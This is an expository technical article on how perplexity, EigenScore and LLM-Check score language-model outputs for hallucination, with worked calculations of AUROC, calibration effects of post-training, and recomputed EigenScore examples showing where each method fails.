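# Perplexity, EigenScore and LLM-Check as hallucination detectors: how they score model outputs and where they fail

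## What the scores read and how a detector is judged

Perplexity, EigenScore and LLM-Check estimate whether a large language model's answer is a hallucination, which here means that it is factually wrong or not supported by the given source. They use only the numbers a model computes while writing or reading text, without looking anything up.

Perplexity, an old measure from language modelling, is calculated from the probabilities the model gave its own words. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud, 2024) introduced EigenScore, which measures how far apart several answers to the same question lie in the model's internal states. *LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues at the University of Maryland, 2024) introduced a set of scores that can be calculated from a single answer.

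Such numbers may carry some information about errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess when uncertain because training and grading reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a false answer began as a guess, the model's internal numbers may differ from those behind a well-supported answer.

### How a language model writes

A language model takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four tokens, where *all* has a probability of 0.44, *the* 0.33, *your* 0.15 and *that* 0.08. To produce text, a program picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it picks a special end token.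 Generating a twenty-token answer therefore produces twenty probability distributions, including the probability of each token the program picked.

The program can pick the most probable token every time, which always gives the same text. More often it samples, picking each token at random in proportion to its probability, so *the* would come up about a third of the time in the example. Sampling several answers to the same question can therefore produce answers that disagree.

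Temperature is a setting that controls how often sampling picks less likely tokens. The model first computes a raw score for each token, in the example 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives the probabilities above. To apply a temperature, the model divides the raw scores by it before the softmax step. In Jurafsky and Martin's calculation, a temperature of 0.5 changes the four probabilities to 0.59, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.02. At 0.1 the top token gets 0.95, and at 10 the four are nearly even. The variety in a set of sampled answers therefore depends on the temperature as well as the model, so temperature affects any score that measures variety.

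### Hidden states, attention maps and teacher forcing

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers, usually 12 to 96 or more according to Jurafsky and Martin. After each layer, the model holds one vector, or list of numbers, for each token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. In the original transformer, each hidden state had 512 numbers.

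A hidden state carries information from earlier tokens as well as its own. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the vector for *it* has to draw on *chicken* to be of any use. Attention does this mixing. For every token, a component called an attention head sets weights on that token and on each earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. An attention map is the table of these weights for one head. For a text of three tokens it might look like this, with made-up numbers:

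| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1.0 | | |
| Token 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| Token 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The upper right is empty because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The diagonal entries (1.0, 0.6, 0.3) are each token's attention weight on itself, and LLM-Check's Attention Score uses only those entries. Each layer has several heads, each with its own map.

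Researchers can collect these values from existing text through teacher forcing, without having the model generate anything. In training, teacher forcing means giving the model the correct preceding text at every step instead of its own guesses. For detection, Sriramanan and colleagues feed a question and a finished answer through a model in one pass and record the hidden states, the attention maps and the probability of each token in the answer. Since the text is already fixed, this model need not be the one that wrote it. They call the setting white-box when the original model's internals are available, and black-box when an open substitute such as Llama-2 processes the text instead. In the black-box setting, the values describe the substitute's internal state, which may differ from that of the model that wrote the answer.

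### The hypotheses behind the scores

Perplexity is used to detect hallucinations on the assumption that a model assigns lower probability to what it has not learned. Sriramanan and colleagues expect factual sentences on topics the training data covered to get a high likelihood. On unfamiliar topics, they expect the model to spread probability more evenly across tokens.

EigenScore rests on the idea that a model's answers vary more when it is making something up. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. Under identical instructions, it sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. LLM-Check extends the idea to a single answer. Because a model often produces the true version in at least some of its samples,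 the method relies on the conjecture that the model's hidden states and attention maps will also look different when it processes a false version.

These scores do not measure truth. A model that has learned a common misconception from its training text can give the false answer high probability and repeat it in every sample, so the error shows neither of the warning signs, low probability and high variety. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a model as "confidently wrong". Farquhar and colleagues target only what they call confabulations, errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, and state that their method "does not guarantee factuality".

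The scores can also understate a model's confidence in an answer. When asked for the capital of France, a model may assign nearly all its probability to answers that mean Paris, but split it among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". Each wording then has a lower probability than the answer they share. How much either problem matters depends on the model and the questions, so researchers test detectors on questions whose answers they already know.

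### Labelling the answers

A typical test starts with a benchmark of questions and reference answers. The model answers each question, a labelling procedure compares the answer with the reference, and the detector scores the answer without seeing the reference. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-evaluates several detectors this way. One of its three datasets, NQ-Open, has 3,610 questions that people typed into Google. For each question, the model wrote one answer at temperature 0.1 for grading and ten more at temperature 1 for methods that need samples. EigenScore therefore measures the spread of the ten samples, while the right-or-wrong label applies to the separate answer written for grading.

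The simplest label is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it has the same wording as the reference. ROUGE-L is more lenient. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. The score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the answer that this sequence covers, and recall, the share of the reference that it covers. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". The shared sequence is one word long, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1, and the score is about 0.29. Chen and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5 and *The Illusion of Progress* uses 0.3, so both would mark this correct answer wrong.

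Other labels try to compare meanings. Chen and colleagues also use a separate language model to convert the answer and the reference into vectors, and accept the answer if the vectors' cosine similarity exceeds 0.9. Some labels instead come from an LLM judge, a language model that classifies the two texts as agreeing or not. Farquhar and colleagues use GPT-4 to check whether the proposed answer means the same as the expected one. *The Illusion of Progress* uses GPT-4o-mini to sort answers into correct, incorrect and refused, and counts refusals as hallucinations. Counting them this way is debatable because a refusal contains no false claim.

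Human labels are the usual standard for checking automatic ones, but they are expensive. For *The Illusion of Progress*, three annotators each judged 200 answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.799. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is complete agreement. In one of their main tests, Sriramanan and colleagues use human annotations of whole passages and treat a passage as hallucinated if it contains any hallucination.

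The labels affect a detector's measured performance even when the detector itself is unchanged. When Chen and colleagues raised the ROUGE-L threshold used for labelling from 0.3 to 0.7 on a dataset of conversational questions, EigenScore's AUROC, the standard measure of detector quality, rose from 76.4% to 83.5%. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more serious problem. If the labels and the detector's scores both depend on something irrelevant, such as answer length, they will agree for the wrong reason. The paper proves that this shared bias systematically skews AUROC rankings. Of the seven labelling methods it compares, LLM judges were the least biased by length.

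### AUROC, thresholds and false alarms

AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one. Take five answers with these suspicion scores:

| Answer | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Wrong |
| B | 0.6 | Right |
| C | 0.4 | Wrong |
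| D | 0.3 | Right |
| E | 0.1 | Right |

Pairing each of the two wrong answers (A and C) with each of the three right ones (B, D and E) gives six pairs. A outranks all three right answers, and C outranks D and E but not B. The detector therefore orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1. Many papers report AUROC as a percentage.

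The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by 100 or taking their exponentials leaves it unchanged. This makes it convenient for comparing scores that run on different scales, but it doesn't set the threshold that a working system needs to decide which answers to flag.

With a threshold of 0.7, the detector in the example flags only A. It catches one of the two wrong answers, so its true positive rate is 50%, and it raises no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches both wrong answers but also flags B, one of the three right answers, so the false positive rate rises to 33%. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots these two rates against each other for every possible threshold.

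No choice among the points on that curve is neutral, and a hospital and a trivia app might reasonably choose differently. In one of their tests, Chen and colleagues pick the threshold that maximizes the G-Mean, $\sqrt{\text{TPR} \times (1-\text{FPR})}$, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. In the example, the G-Mean is 0.71 for the high threshold and 0.82 for the low one, so this method selects the low threshold. Calculating the G-Mean requires labelled answers, so even a score that involves no training needs some labelled data to set a threshold this way.

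The true positive rate at 5% false positives is the share of wrong answers a detector catches when the evaluator sets its threshold to flag no more than 5% of right answers. Detectors with nearly the same AUROC can differ substantially on this measure. In a test by Sriramanan and colleagues, the Attention Score reached an AUROC of 72.3% computed with Llama-2-7B and 71.7% with Vicuna-7B, another open model. At 5% false positives, the Llama-2 version caught 15.0% of the hallucinated passages and the Vicuna version caught 24.6%.

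Half the passages in the test set were hallucinated, but few real systems would produce that proportion. If one answer in ten were wrong, 1,000 answers would contain 100 errors. A detector with a 15% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate would catch 15 of those errors and flag 45 of the 900 correct answers, so three out of four warnings would be false.

### Semantic entropy and trained probes

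Studies throughout this literature compare these detectors with two other kinds. One is semantic entropy, from Farquhar and colleagues, which also samples several answers to one question but compares their meanings as text. A language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. The score is the entropy of the groups, $-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability of group $c$. A counting version uses each group's share of the sample as its probability, so it needs only the text of the answers. With this version, ten answers in groups of six, three and one have an entropy of about 0.90. Ten answers with one meaning give 0, and ten with different meanings give 2.30. The main version weights the groups by the model's token probabilities. It averaged an AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for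 entropy computed without grouping.

A trained probe is a small classifier that learns to recognize wrong answers from a model's hidden states. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes the simplest form, which takes one hidden state $u$ from a model whose weights stay fixed and computes $\sigma(w^\top u)$. The vector $w$ holds one learned weight for each number in $u$, and the function $\sigma$ converts the weighted sum into a probability of hallucination. Learning $w$ requires labelled answers.

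Probes may learn the peculiarities of their training data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports near-random performance outside that data, both for simple probes and for more elaborate trained detectors. Earlier work cited in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found somewhat better results, with probes carrying over between similar kinds of task, such as recalling facts, but failing across very different ones. Much of the appeal of perplexity, EigenScore and LLM-Check is that they do not learn from labelled errors.

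| Score | What it reads | Answers per question | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | The probability of each token in the answer | One | Token probabilities from the answering model or a substitute |
| EigenScore | The hidden state of each answer's last token, at a middle layer | Several; Chen and colleagues use ten | Hidden states, normally those of the answering model |
| LLM-Check | Hidden states, attention maps and output probabilities | One | Internals of the answering model or of an open substitute |

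## Perplexity: scoring an answer by the probability of its words

Perplexity began as a way to compare language models. The more probability a model gives to the words that actually come next in text it did not see in training, the lower its perplexity. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues, 2025) credits the measure to a 1977 paper by Jelinek and colleagues, and cites a 1983 study that found higher perplexity was associated with more errors.

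Later work applied the same arithmetic to single outputs. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, tested it on speech recognition and machine translation. They replaced outputs with reference texts, starting with the most uncertain, and measured how much faster average quality rose than under random replacement. A perfect ordering scores 100% and an uninformative one scores 0%. Ranking outputs by the average log-probability of their tokens scored 65.9% on clean audiobook recordings and 45.8% on English-to-German translation. Malinin and Gales attribute the lower translation result to the quality measure, which counts word overlap with a reference and so gives lower scores to good translations that use different words.

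In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) used perplexity to decide whether a system should show its output. It worked worst on unfamiliar material, where a warning would be most useful. They trained a model to summarize BBC articles and had people rate its summaries from 1 to 5. On BBC articles, the rank correlation between low perplexity and high ratings was 0.256, where 1 would mean identical orderings and 0 no relation. On summaries of casual dialogues, which the model had not trained on, the correlation fell to 0.068. Perplexity was also a poor indicator that the input was unfamiliar. It tended to be lower on CNN and Daily Mail articles than on BBC ones, even though a common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted".

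### The formula and its relatives

For an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to a prompt $x$, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right)$$

Here $p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$ is the probability the model gives to token $t$ after reading the prompt and the earlier part of the answer. Perplexity has a minimum of 1, reached when every token in the answer has probability 1. If every token had probability 1/4, the perplexity would be 4, the same as if the model had chosen each token at random from four equally likely options.

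Dividing by $T$ keeps long answers from looking improbable just because they are long. Four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.66, and twenty such tokens have 0.12. Both answers have a perplexity of 1.11. (Length can still affect the score in other ways, which a later section covers.)

Chen and colleagues leave out the exponential and call the average inside it perplexity, while Sriramanan and colleagues keep the exponential. An answer that scores 0.684 in one paper would score 1.98 in the other. Both versions rank answers identically, so the AUROC is the same, but a threshold set for one version must be converted before it is used with the other. The choice does affect the Pearson correlation, which Chen and colleagues also report, because it depends on the distances between scores as well as their order.

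Length-normalized entropy, which Malinin and Gales proposed, extends the calculation to several sampled answers. It is the average of their log-perplexities, meaning perplexities without the exponential:

$$H = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{T_k}\sum_{t=1}^{T_k} \ln p(y_t^{k} \mid y_{<t}^{k}, x)$$

where $K$ is the number of samples and $T_k$ the length of sample $k$. Three samples with log-perplexities of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 give a score of 0.5. The score describes the question more than any one answer, and unlike semantic entropy it does not check whether the samples agree in meaning.

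Logit entropy, one of the LLM-Check scores, goes back to a single answer but also uses the probabilities of tokens the program did not pick. At each position it takes the $k$ most probable tokens and calculates

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_t^{(j)} \ln p_t^{(j)}$$

where $p_t^{(j)}$ is the probability of the $j$th most likely token at position $t$. In the earlier "So long and thanks for" example, with probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, the entropy over all four tokens is 1.21, and over the top two it is 0.73. Sriramanan and colleagues cut off the rest of the vocabulary because they expect very unlikely tokens to add mostly noise.

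Entropy and perplexity can differ. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and sampling picks the second. That token contributes 2.30 to the log-perplexity, but the entropy at that position is only 0.33. If the model instead gives ten tokens 0.1 each, both numbers are 2.30. Malinin and Gales explain that entropy relates to the chance of some error at a position, while the log-probability relates to the chance that the chosen token is an error. In their translation test, a score built from entropies reached 28.1%, compared with 45.8% for a score built from the probabilities of the tokens produced. They attribute the gap to the many acceptable ways of continuing a translation, which raise the entropy even when the chosen word is fine. Open-ended chat answers also have many acceptable continuations, so the same problem could arise there.

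### How averaging hides a doubtful word

If a four-token answer ends in a date and its tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, their negative logarithms are 0.105, 0.223, 0.105 and 2.303. The average is 0.684, so the perplexity is 1.98. If the model continues with sixteen more tokens at 0.9 each, the average falls to 0.221 and the perplexity to 1.25. The date still has a probability of 0.1, but it affects the average less because it is now one of twenty tokens instead of one of four.

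| Answer | Average negative log-probability | Perplexity | Highest average in any four-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.684 | 1.98 | 0.684 |
| The same, then sixteen tokens at 0.9 | 0.221 | 1.25 | 0.684 |
| Twenty tokens at 0.8 | 0.223 | 1.25 | 0.223 |

The answer in the last row has no very doubtful token, yet it has the same perplexity as the answer with the doubtful date. Chen and colleagues make the related criticism that tokens contribute unequally to the meaning of a sentence. The average, however, gives a comma as much weight as a date.

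Windowing is meant to fix the dilution. LLM-Check's windowed entropy calculates the logit entropy over short, overlapping stretches of the answer and keeps the highest value. The table applies the same method to log-probabilities, which are already available. The four-token window around the date scores 0.684 no matter how much text follows, which separates the second answer from the third.

This fix requires someone to choose the window's length, and a long answer is more likely to contain a high-scoring window by chance because it has more windows. A window's score also doesn't show why a token in it had low probability. The unlikely token might be a date or just the first word of a new sentence.

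### What a low probability can mean

*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) separates three kinds of uncertainty in token probabilities: uncertainty about which claim to make next, which words to use for it, and what the fact is. Only the last matters for fact-checking, and the other two add noise.

Suppose a model is writing a biography and has reached the words "She was born in". It might give a probability of 0.45 to "1947", 0.05 to "1949" and the remaining 0.5 to various towns. If it picks "1947", that token adds 0.80 to the sum of negative logarithms. Most of that 0.80 reflects uncertainty about whether to give a year or a place. "1947" has 90% of the probability given to the two years, and a score based on that share would be only 0.11. The paper's own method, Claim-Conditioned Probability, tries to isolate uncertainty about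 the claim itself, in this case which year to give, by removing the effects of wording and of the type of claim.

Because perplexity averages over tokens, uncertainty about wording can also raise the score of a short answer more than that of a long one. Suppose the model in the earlier example, which is certain that the capital of France is Paris, gives a probability of 1/3 each to starting with "Paris", "The" and "It's", and has no doubt about any later token. The one-token answer "Paris" then has a perplexity of 3, while "The capital of France is Paris", if it takes six tokens, has a perplexity of 1.20. A detector with a threshold of 2 would flag only the short answer, although both state the same fact with the same certainty.

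Rare words cause a similar problem. An unusual surname can have a low probability even when it is right, because little in the preceding text points to it. Perplexity also differs between types of text. Kotti and colleagues calculated the perplexity of 2,254 code files from 881 GitHub projects, using 18 models. Shell scripts had high perplexity across the models and Java files had low perplexity. Strongly typed languages, which restrict how a program may mix kinds of data, generally had lower perplexity than dynamically typed ones, and comments raised perplexity modestly. The researchers did not label the files as right or wrong, so the study does not measure error detection, but the results suggest that a single threshold would flag more Shell than Java even if both contained equally many mistakes. Perplexity also varied with the model, so a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another.

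### What post-training does to the probabilities

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, often come close to this. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested calibration for meanings as well as tokens. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models they tested were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a full sentence.

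The study's explanation starts from the training objective. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning for each question in a set, but that meaning is right for only 60% of the questions. Lowering those probabilities would improve the model's predictions of the training text, so training should already have lowered them if the correction was easy to learn. This reasoning doesn't apply to later training with other objectives, and many of the chat-tuned models in the study were overconfident.

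Several 2026 papers examine this later stage, called post-training. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on multiple-choice questions. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting predictions into confidence bands. The error averaged 0.06 for the base versions and 0.19 for the tuned ones, and rose to 0.22 when the tuned versions also used the chat format. Accuracy went up at both steps. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that standard training will keep damaging calibration as long as evaluations reward accuracy without measuring calibration.

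Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, explain the mechanism by comparing training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to match example texts, so its probabilities still track how often things occur in the data. Reinforcement learning moves probability toward outputs that earn more reward. Even a slightly better output gains probability at each update, and after many updates its probability can approach 1. Direct preference optimization has a similar effect because it trains the model to widen the gap between preferred and rejected answers. When Xie and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B further supervised training on answers that included its own correct reasoning, calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034.

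An overconfident model's probabilities can still separate right answers from wrong ones. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, give the example of a model whose confidence is 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. Its calibration is poor, but its AUROC is 100%. In their tests of 14 chat models on multiple-choice questions, the average AUROC for the probability of the chosen letter ranged from 51.8% for Falcon 7B to 85.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. Models that answered more questions correctly generally had a higher AUROC, but they were not better calibrated.

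These results are encouraging for perplexity, but multiple choice is an easy case because the answer is a single letter, with no phrasing to choose and nothing to average. In longer answers, sharpening the probabilities can change the ranking. For example, a model that chooses between two options at every step might give the two tokens of answer A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.41, and the two tokens of answer B 0.6 each. A then has a slightly lower perplexity, 1.65 against 1.67. If post-training squares the odds of every token, 0.9 becomes 0.99, 0.6 becomes 0.69 and 0.41 becomes 0.33. The perplexity of A rises to 1.76 and that of B falls to 1.44, which makes A clearly the more suspect answer.

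Because so many different free-text answers are possible, Xie and colleagues don't use an answer's probability as a confidence score. Instead, they ask the model whether its answer is correct and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a model's reported confidence in an answer is higher when the answer appears as its own reply than when the same answer appears in the user's message.

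### A proof that confident copying hides errors

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that some errors barely affect perplexity. They study a copying task, where every answer is clearly right or wrong. The model reads a string of bits followed by a stop symbol, such as 01010|, and has to repeat the bits.

The proof makes several assumptions. The model is a transformer of the usual kind for text generation, with a way of encoding positions that meets a mathematical condition called compactness, as most current ones do. It always picks the most probable token, and its calculations never assign a probability of exactly zero. There is also some infinite bit string whose opening stretches, of every length, the model copies correctly with a probability of at least $1-\gamma$ for each bit, where $\gamma$ is below 1/2. Then for any small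 $\epsilon$ and every sufficiently large length $N$, there is another string $\beta_N$ that the model copies wrongly even though

$$\text{log-perplexity}(\beta_N) < -\ln(1-\gamma) + \epsilon$$

If the model copies the first string with complete certainty, $\gamma$ is $0$ and the log-perplexity of the miscopied strings approaches $0$ as they get longer.

The argument uses an earlier theorem by Pasten and colleagues. Under this theorem, such a transformer gives nearly the same output probabilities to two inputs of equal length if they end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough share of positions. Flipping one bit of a long string that the model copies well changes only $1/N$ of the positions, so the model still writes the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. That error adds one large term to the sum in the perplexity formula, but the term has a fixed upper limit, so dividing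 by $N$ shrinks it toward zero as $N$ grows.

Suppose the string has 1,000 bits and the model gives a probability of 0.999 to every bit except the flipped one, which gets 0.001. The flipped bit contributes 6.9 to the sum, but the perplexity is only 1.008. This is a more extreme case of the dilution in the date example.

Veličković and colleagues checked the prediction on a small transformer trained for copying and on Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose model from Google. They compared a string of all zeros with one that was all zeros except for a final 1. As the strings got longer, the output probabilities for the two became more alike, the chance of writing the final 1 fell sharply, and the log-perplexities converged. The Gemma results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted an early end to its answer, but the trends matched the theory.

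The paper's target is model selection, the practice of choosing the model with the lowest perplexity on a set of known answers. Its second argument concerns a simplified model that makes yes-or-no decisions, always with the same confidence $1-\gamma$. If its accuracy is $a$, its log-perplexity on the correct answers is

$$-a\ln(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\ln\gamma$$

A model with 75% accuracy and 70% confidence scores 0.57, while one with 80% accuracy and 99% confidence scores 0.93. Lower scores are better, so perplexity favours the less accurate model. At 99% confidence, a model would need about 88% accuracy to match the score of 0.57. Veličković and colleagues plot this break-even accuracy for different levels of confidence. Perplexity can also wrongly reward confidence, because a hesitant but fairly accurate model can lower its perplexity by becoming more confident while its accuracy drops.

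To see whether this happens in practice, they trained a transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On strings of the lengths used in training, copies with lower perplexity were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 bits, eight times the longest training length, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities.

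These results do not transfer directly to hallucination detection, because the two uses measure the perplexity of different texts. In model selection, researchers know the correct answer and measure the probability the model assigns to it, so a confident error raises perplexity. A hallucination detector has only the answer the model wrote, so it measures the perplexity of that answer. If the simplified model above always has 99% confidence in what it writes, its right and wrong answers get the same score, and the AUROC is 0.5 regardless of its accuracy.

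The copying proof bears more directly on detection because when the model miscopies $\beta_N$, it writes the original string and, by the same continuity argument, gives high probability to every bit it writes, including the wrong one. With the made-up numbers above, the perplexity of this output is about 1.001. Windowing would expose the error if someone fed the correct string through the model, because the model would give the flipped bit a low probability. It cannot expose the error in the model's own output, where every bit has high probability.

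The proof shows only that such strings exist once the length is large enough. It does not show how common they are, so it sets no limit on how well perplexity can rank answers to ordinary questions.

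## EigenScore: scoring a question by how far sampled answers spread

EigenScore compares several answers sampled from the model for the same question, whereas perplexity uses only one. Chen and colleagues expect hidden states to preserve meaning better than words or token probabilities do, so answers that mean the same should have similar hidden states even when their wording differs. EigenScore also doesn't need the separate language model that semantic entropy uses to group answers.

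### From ten answers to one number

EigenScore samples ten answers at a temperature of 0.5, choosing each token from the five most probable ones. It then takes the hidden state of each answer's last token at the middle layer. This vector can represent the whole answer because attention lets the last token use information from all the tokens before it. In LLaMA-7B, Meta's open model, which the paper uses for its worked examples, the vector has 4,096 coordinates.

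Next, the program subtracts from each vector the average of that vector's own coordinates, a step called centring. It then takes the dot product of every pair of vectors by multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. The dot products fill a table with ten rows and ten columns:

$$\Sigma = Z^\top J_d Z$$

Here $Z$ has one column for each answer, and $J_d$ centres each column over its $d$ coordinates. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the squared length of each centred vector. An off-diagonal entry is large when two centred vectors are long and point the same way.

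Finally, the program adds a small constant $\alpha = 0.001$ to each diagonal entry and averages the logarithms of the resulting matrix's eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K$, where $K$ is the number of answers:

$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

Each eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ measures how far the vectors extend in one of a set of perpendicular directions. It is the sum of the vectors' squared lengths along that direction. The determinant, $\det$, is the product of the eigenvalues. *Law of Log Determinant of Sample Covariance Matrix* (Cai, Liang and Zhou, 2013) cites a formula from random geometry in which the square root of the determinant is a volume. For two vectors, this is the area of the parallelogram that has them as sides, and for ten, it is the volume of the corresponding ten-dimensional shape.

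The table shows this for two vectors of length 1, using base-10 logarithms for the score:

| Dot product | Eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ | Area | Score with $\alpha = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perpendicular) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 (similar) | 1.9 and 0.1 | 0.44 | −0.36 |
| 1 (identical) | 2 and 0 | 0 | −1.35 |

As the vectors move closer together, the parallelogram flattens and the score falls. If the vectors are identical, the area is zero and its logarithm is undefined. Adding $\alpha$ avoids this by raising the second eigenvalue from 0 to 0.001.

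### Recomputing the published cases

Chen and colleagues publish the sampled answers, eigenvalues and scores for several Google queries. When they asked LLaMA-7B who had won the most Stanley Cups, it answered "the detroit red wings" every time. (The correct answer is the Montreal Canadiens.) The eigenvalues are 5.235 and nine copies of 0.001, so the score is

$$\frac{\log_{10} 5.235 + 9\log_{10} 0.001}{10} = \frac{0.719 - 27}{10} = -2.63$$

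This matches the published score. Natural logarithms would give −6.05, so the paper evidently uses base 10, although its formula doesn't specify a base.

For a question about the German princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor, the model correctly answered "electors" every time, and the EigenScore was also −2.63. Chen and colleagues flag scores above −1.74, the threshold that maximized the G-Mean, so neither answer is flagged. No other threshold could separate them, because the score depends only on how much the answers vary.

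| Question | Sampled answers | Different wordings | Score | Label of the graded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the Holy Roman Emperor? | "electors" every time | 1 | −2.63 | Right |
| Who has won the most Stanley Cups? | "the detroit red wings" every time | 1 | −2.63 | Wrong |
| From whom did the US win independence? | England, Britain, Great Britain | 3 | −2.23 | Right |
| Who said "have you no sense of decency"? | Five say Welch, four McCarthy, one Stalin | 5 | −1.85 | Right |
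| When did Mass in Latin stop? | Nine say 1969, one says 1965 | 6 | −1.59 | Wrong |
| Where does the body best absorb iron? | Small intestine, intestines, liver, fat, fatty tissues | 7 | −1.40 | Wrong |

The iron question shows how mixed answers raise the score. Its eigenvalues are 3.716, 0.434, 0.378, 0.175, 0.099, 0.042, 0.025 and three copies of 0.001. Their base-10 logarithms add up to −13.95, and dividing by the ten eigenvalues gives a score of −1.40. The label is debatable because the graded answer was "in the small intestine" and the reference was "in the duodenum", which is the first part of the small intestine.

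In this table, the score rises with the number of different wordings. The paper doesn't comment on this pattern, but the pattern follows from the method. Identical answers to the same question produce identical hidden states, so every exact repeat leaves one eigenvalue at $\alpha$. The ten iron answers have seven different wordings, and three of their eigenvalues are 0.001. Of the paper's eleven main examples, all five with six or more wordings score above the threshold, and all four with three or fewer score below it. Of the two with five wordings, one scores above the threshold and one below.

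EigenScore can be misleading when the wording of the answers varies much more or less than their meaning. Nine of the ten answers about the Latin Mass give the same year, but they include "1969", "in 1969", "around 1969" and two longer sentences. Half the answers to the decency question name the wrong person, but there are only five wordings among the answers. EigenScore is therefore higher, meaning more suspect, for the Mass question (−1.59) than for the decency question (−1.85). The counting version of semantic entropy, with answers grouped by year or person, gives the opposite order, 0.33 for the Mass question and 0.94 for the decency question. EigenScore's ranking still matches the correctness labels, because the graded answer to the Mass question was marked wrong against the reference "from 1967 onwards" and the graded answer to the decency question happened to be right.

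Even punctuation can change the score. For another question, the samples included both "robert f. kennedy" and "robert f kennedy". The smallest eigenvalue above $\alpha$ is 0.0052, probably because of this pair. This eigenvalue contributes −0.23 to the score, while an exact repeat would have contributed −0.30.

The decency example also shows that EigenScore gives a single score to the whole set of sampled answers to a question. A user could receive "joe stalin", one of the ten samples, with the same passing score as "Joseph N. Welch". A correct answer also fails if the other samples vary enough. The graded answer may not be among the samples at all. When the model was asked for the second book in the *Alchemyst* series, its graded answer was the full title of the first book, which none of the ten samples gave in that form.

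Some questions also have many acceptable answers. *Generation Space Size* (2025), a study of how open-ended prompts are, calculated a related score for ordinary chat requests. "Is water wet? (short answer only)" scored −2.76, while "Please make some comment" scored higher, at −1.89. The second prompt can be answered in many different ways without saying anything false, so a single threshold would tend to flag open-ended requests more often than narrow ones.

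### How the constant α sets the price of repetition

Chen and colleagues describe $\alpha$ as a small term that keeps the determinant from being zero, but it also affects the ranking. With ten answers, each exact repeat contributes $\log_{10}(\alpha)/10$ to the score, which is −0.2 when $\alpha$ is 0.01, −0.3 when it is 0.001 and −0.6 when it is one millionth. Adding $\alpha$ barely changes large eigenvalues.

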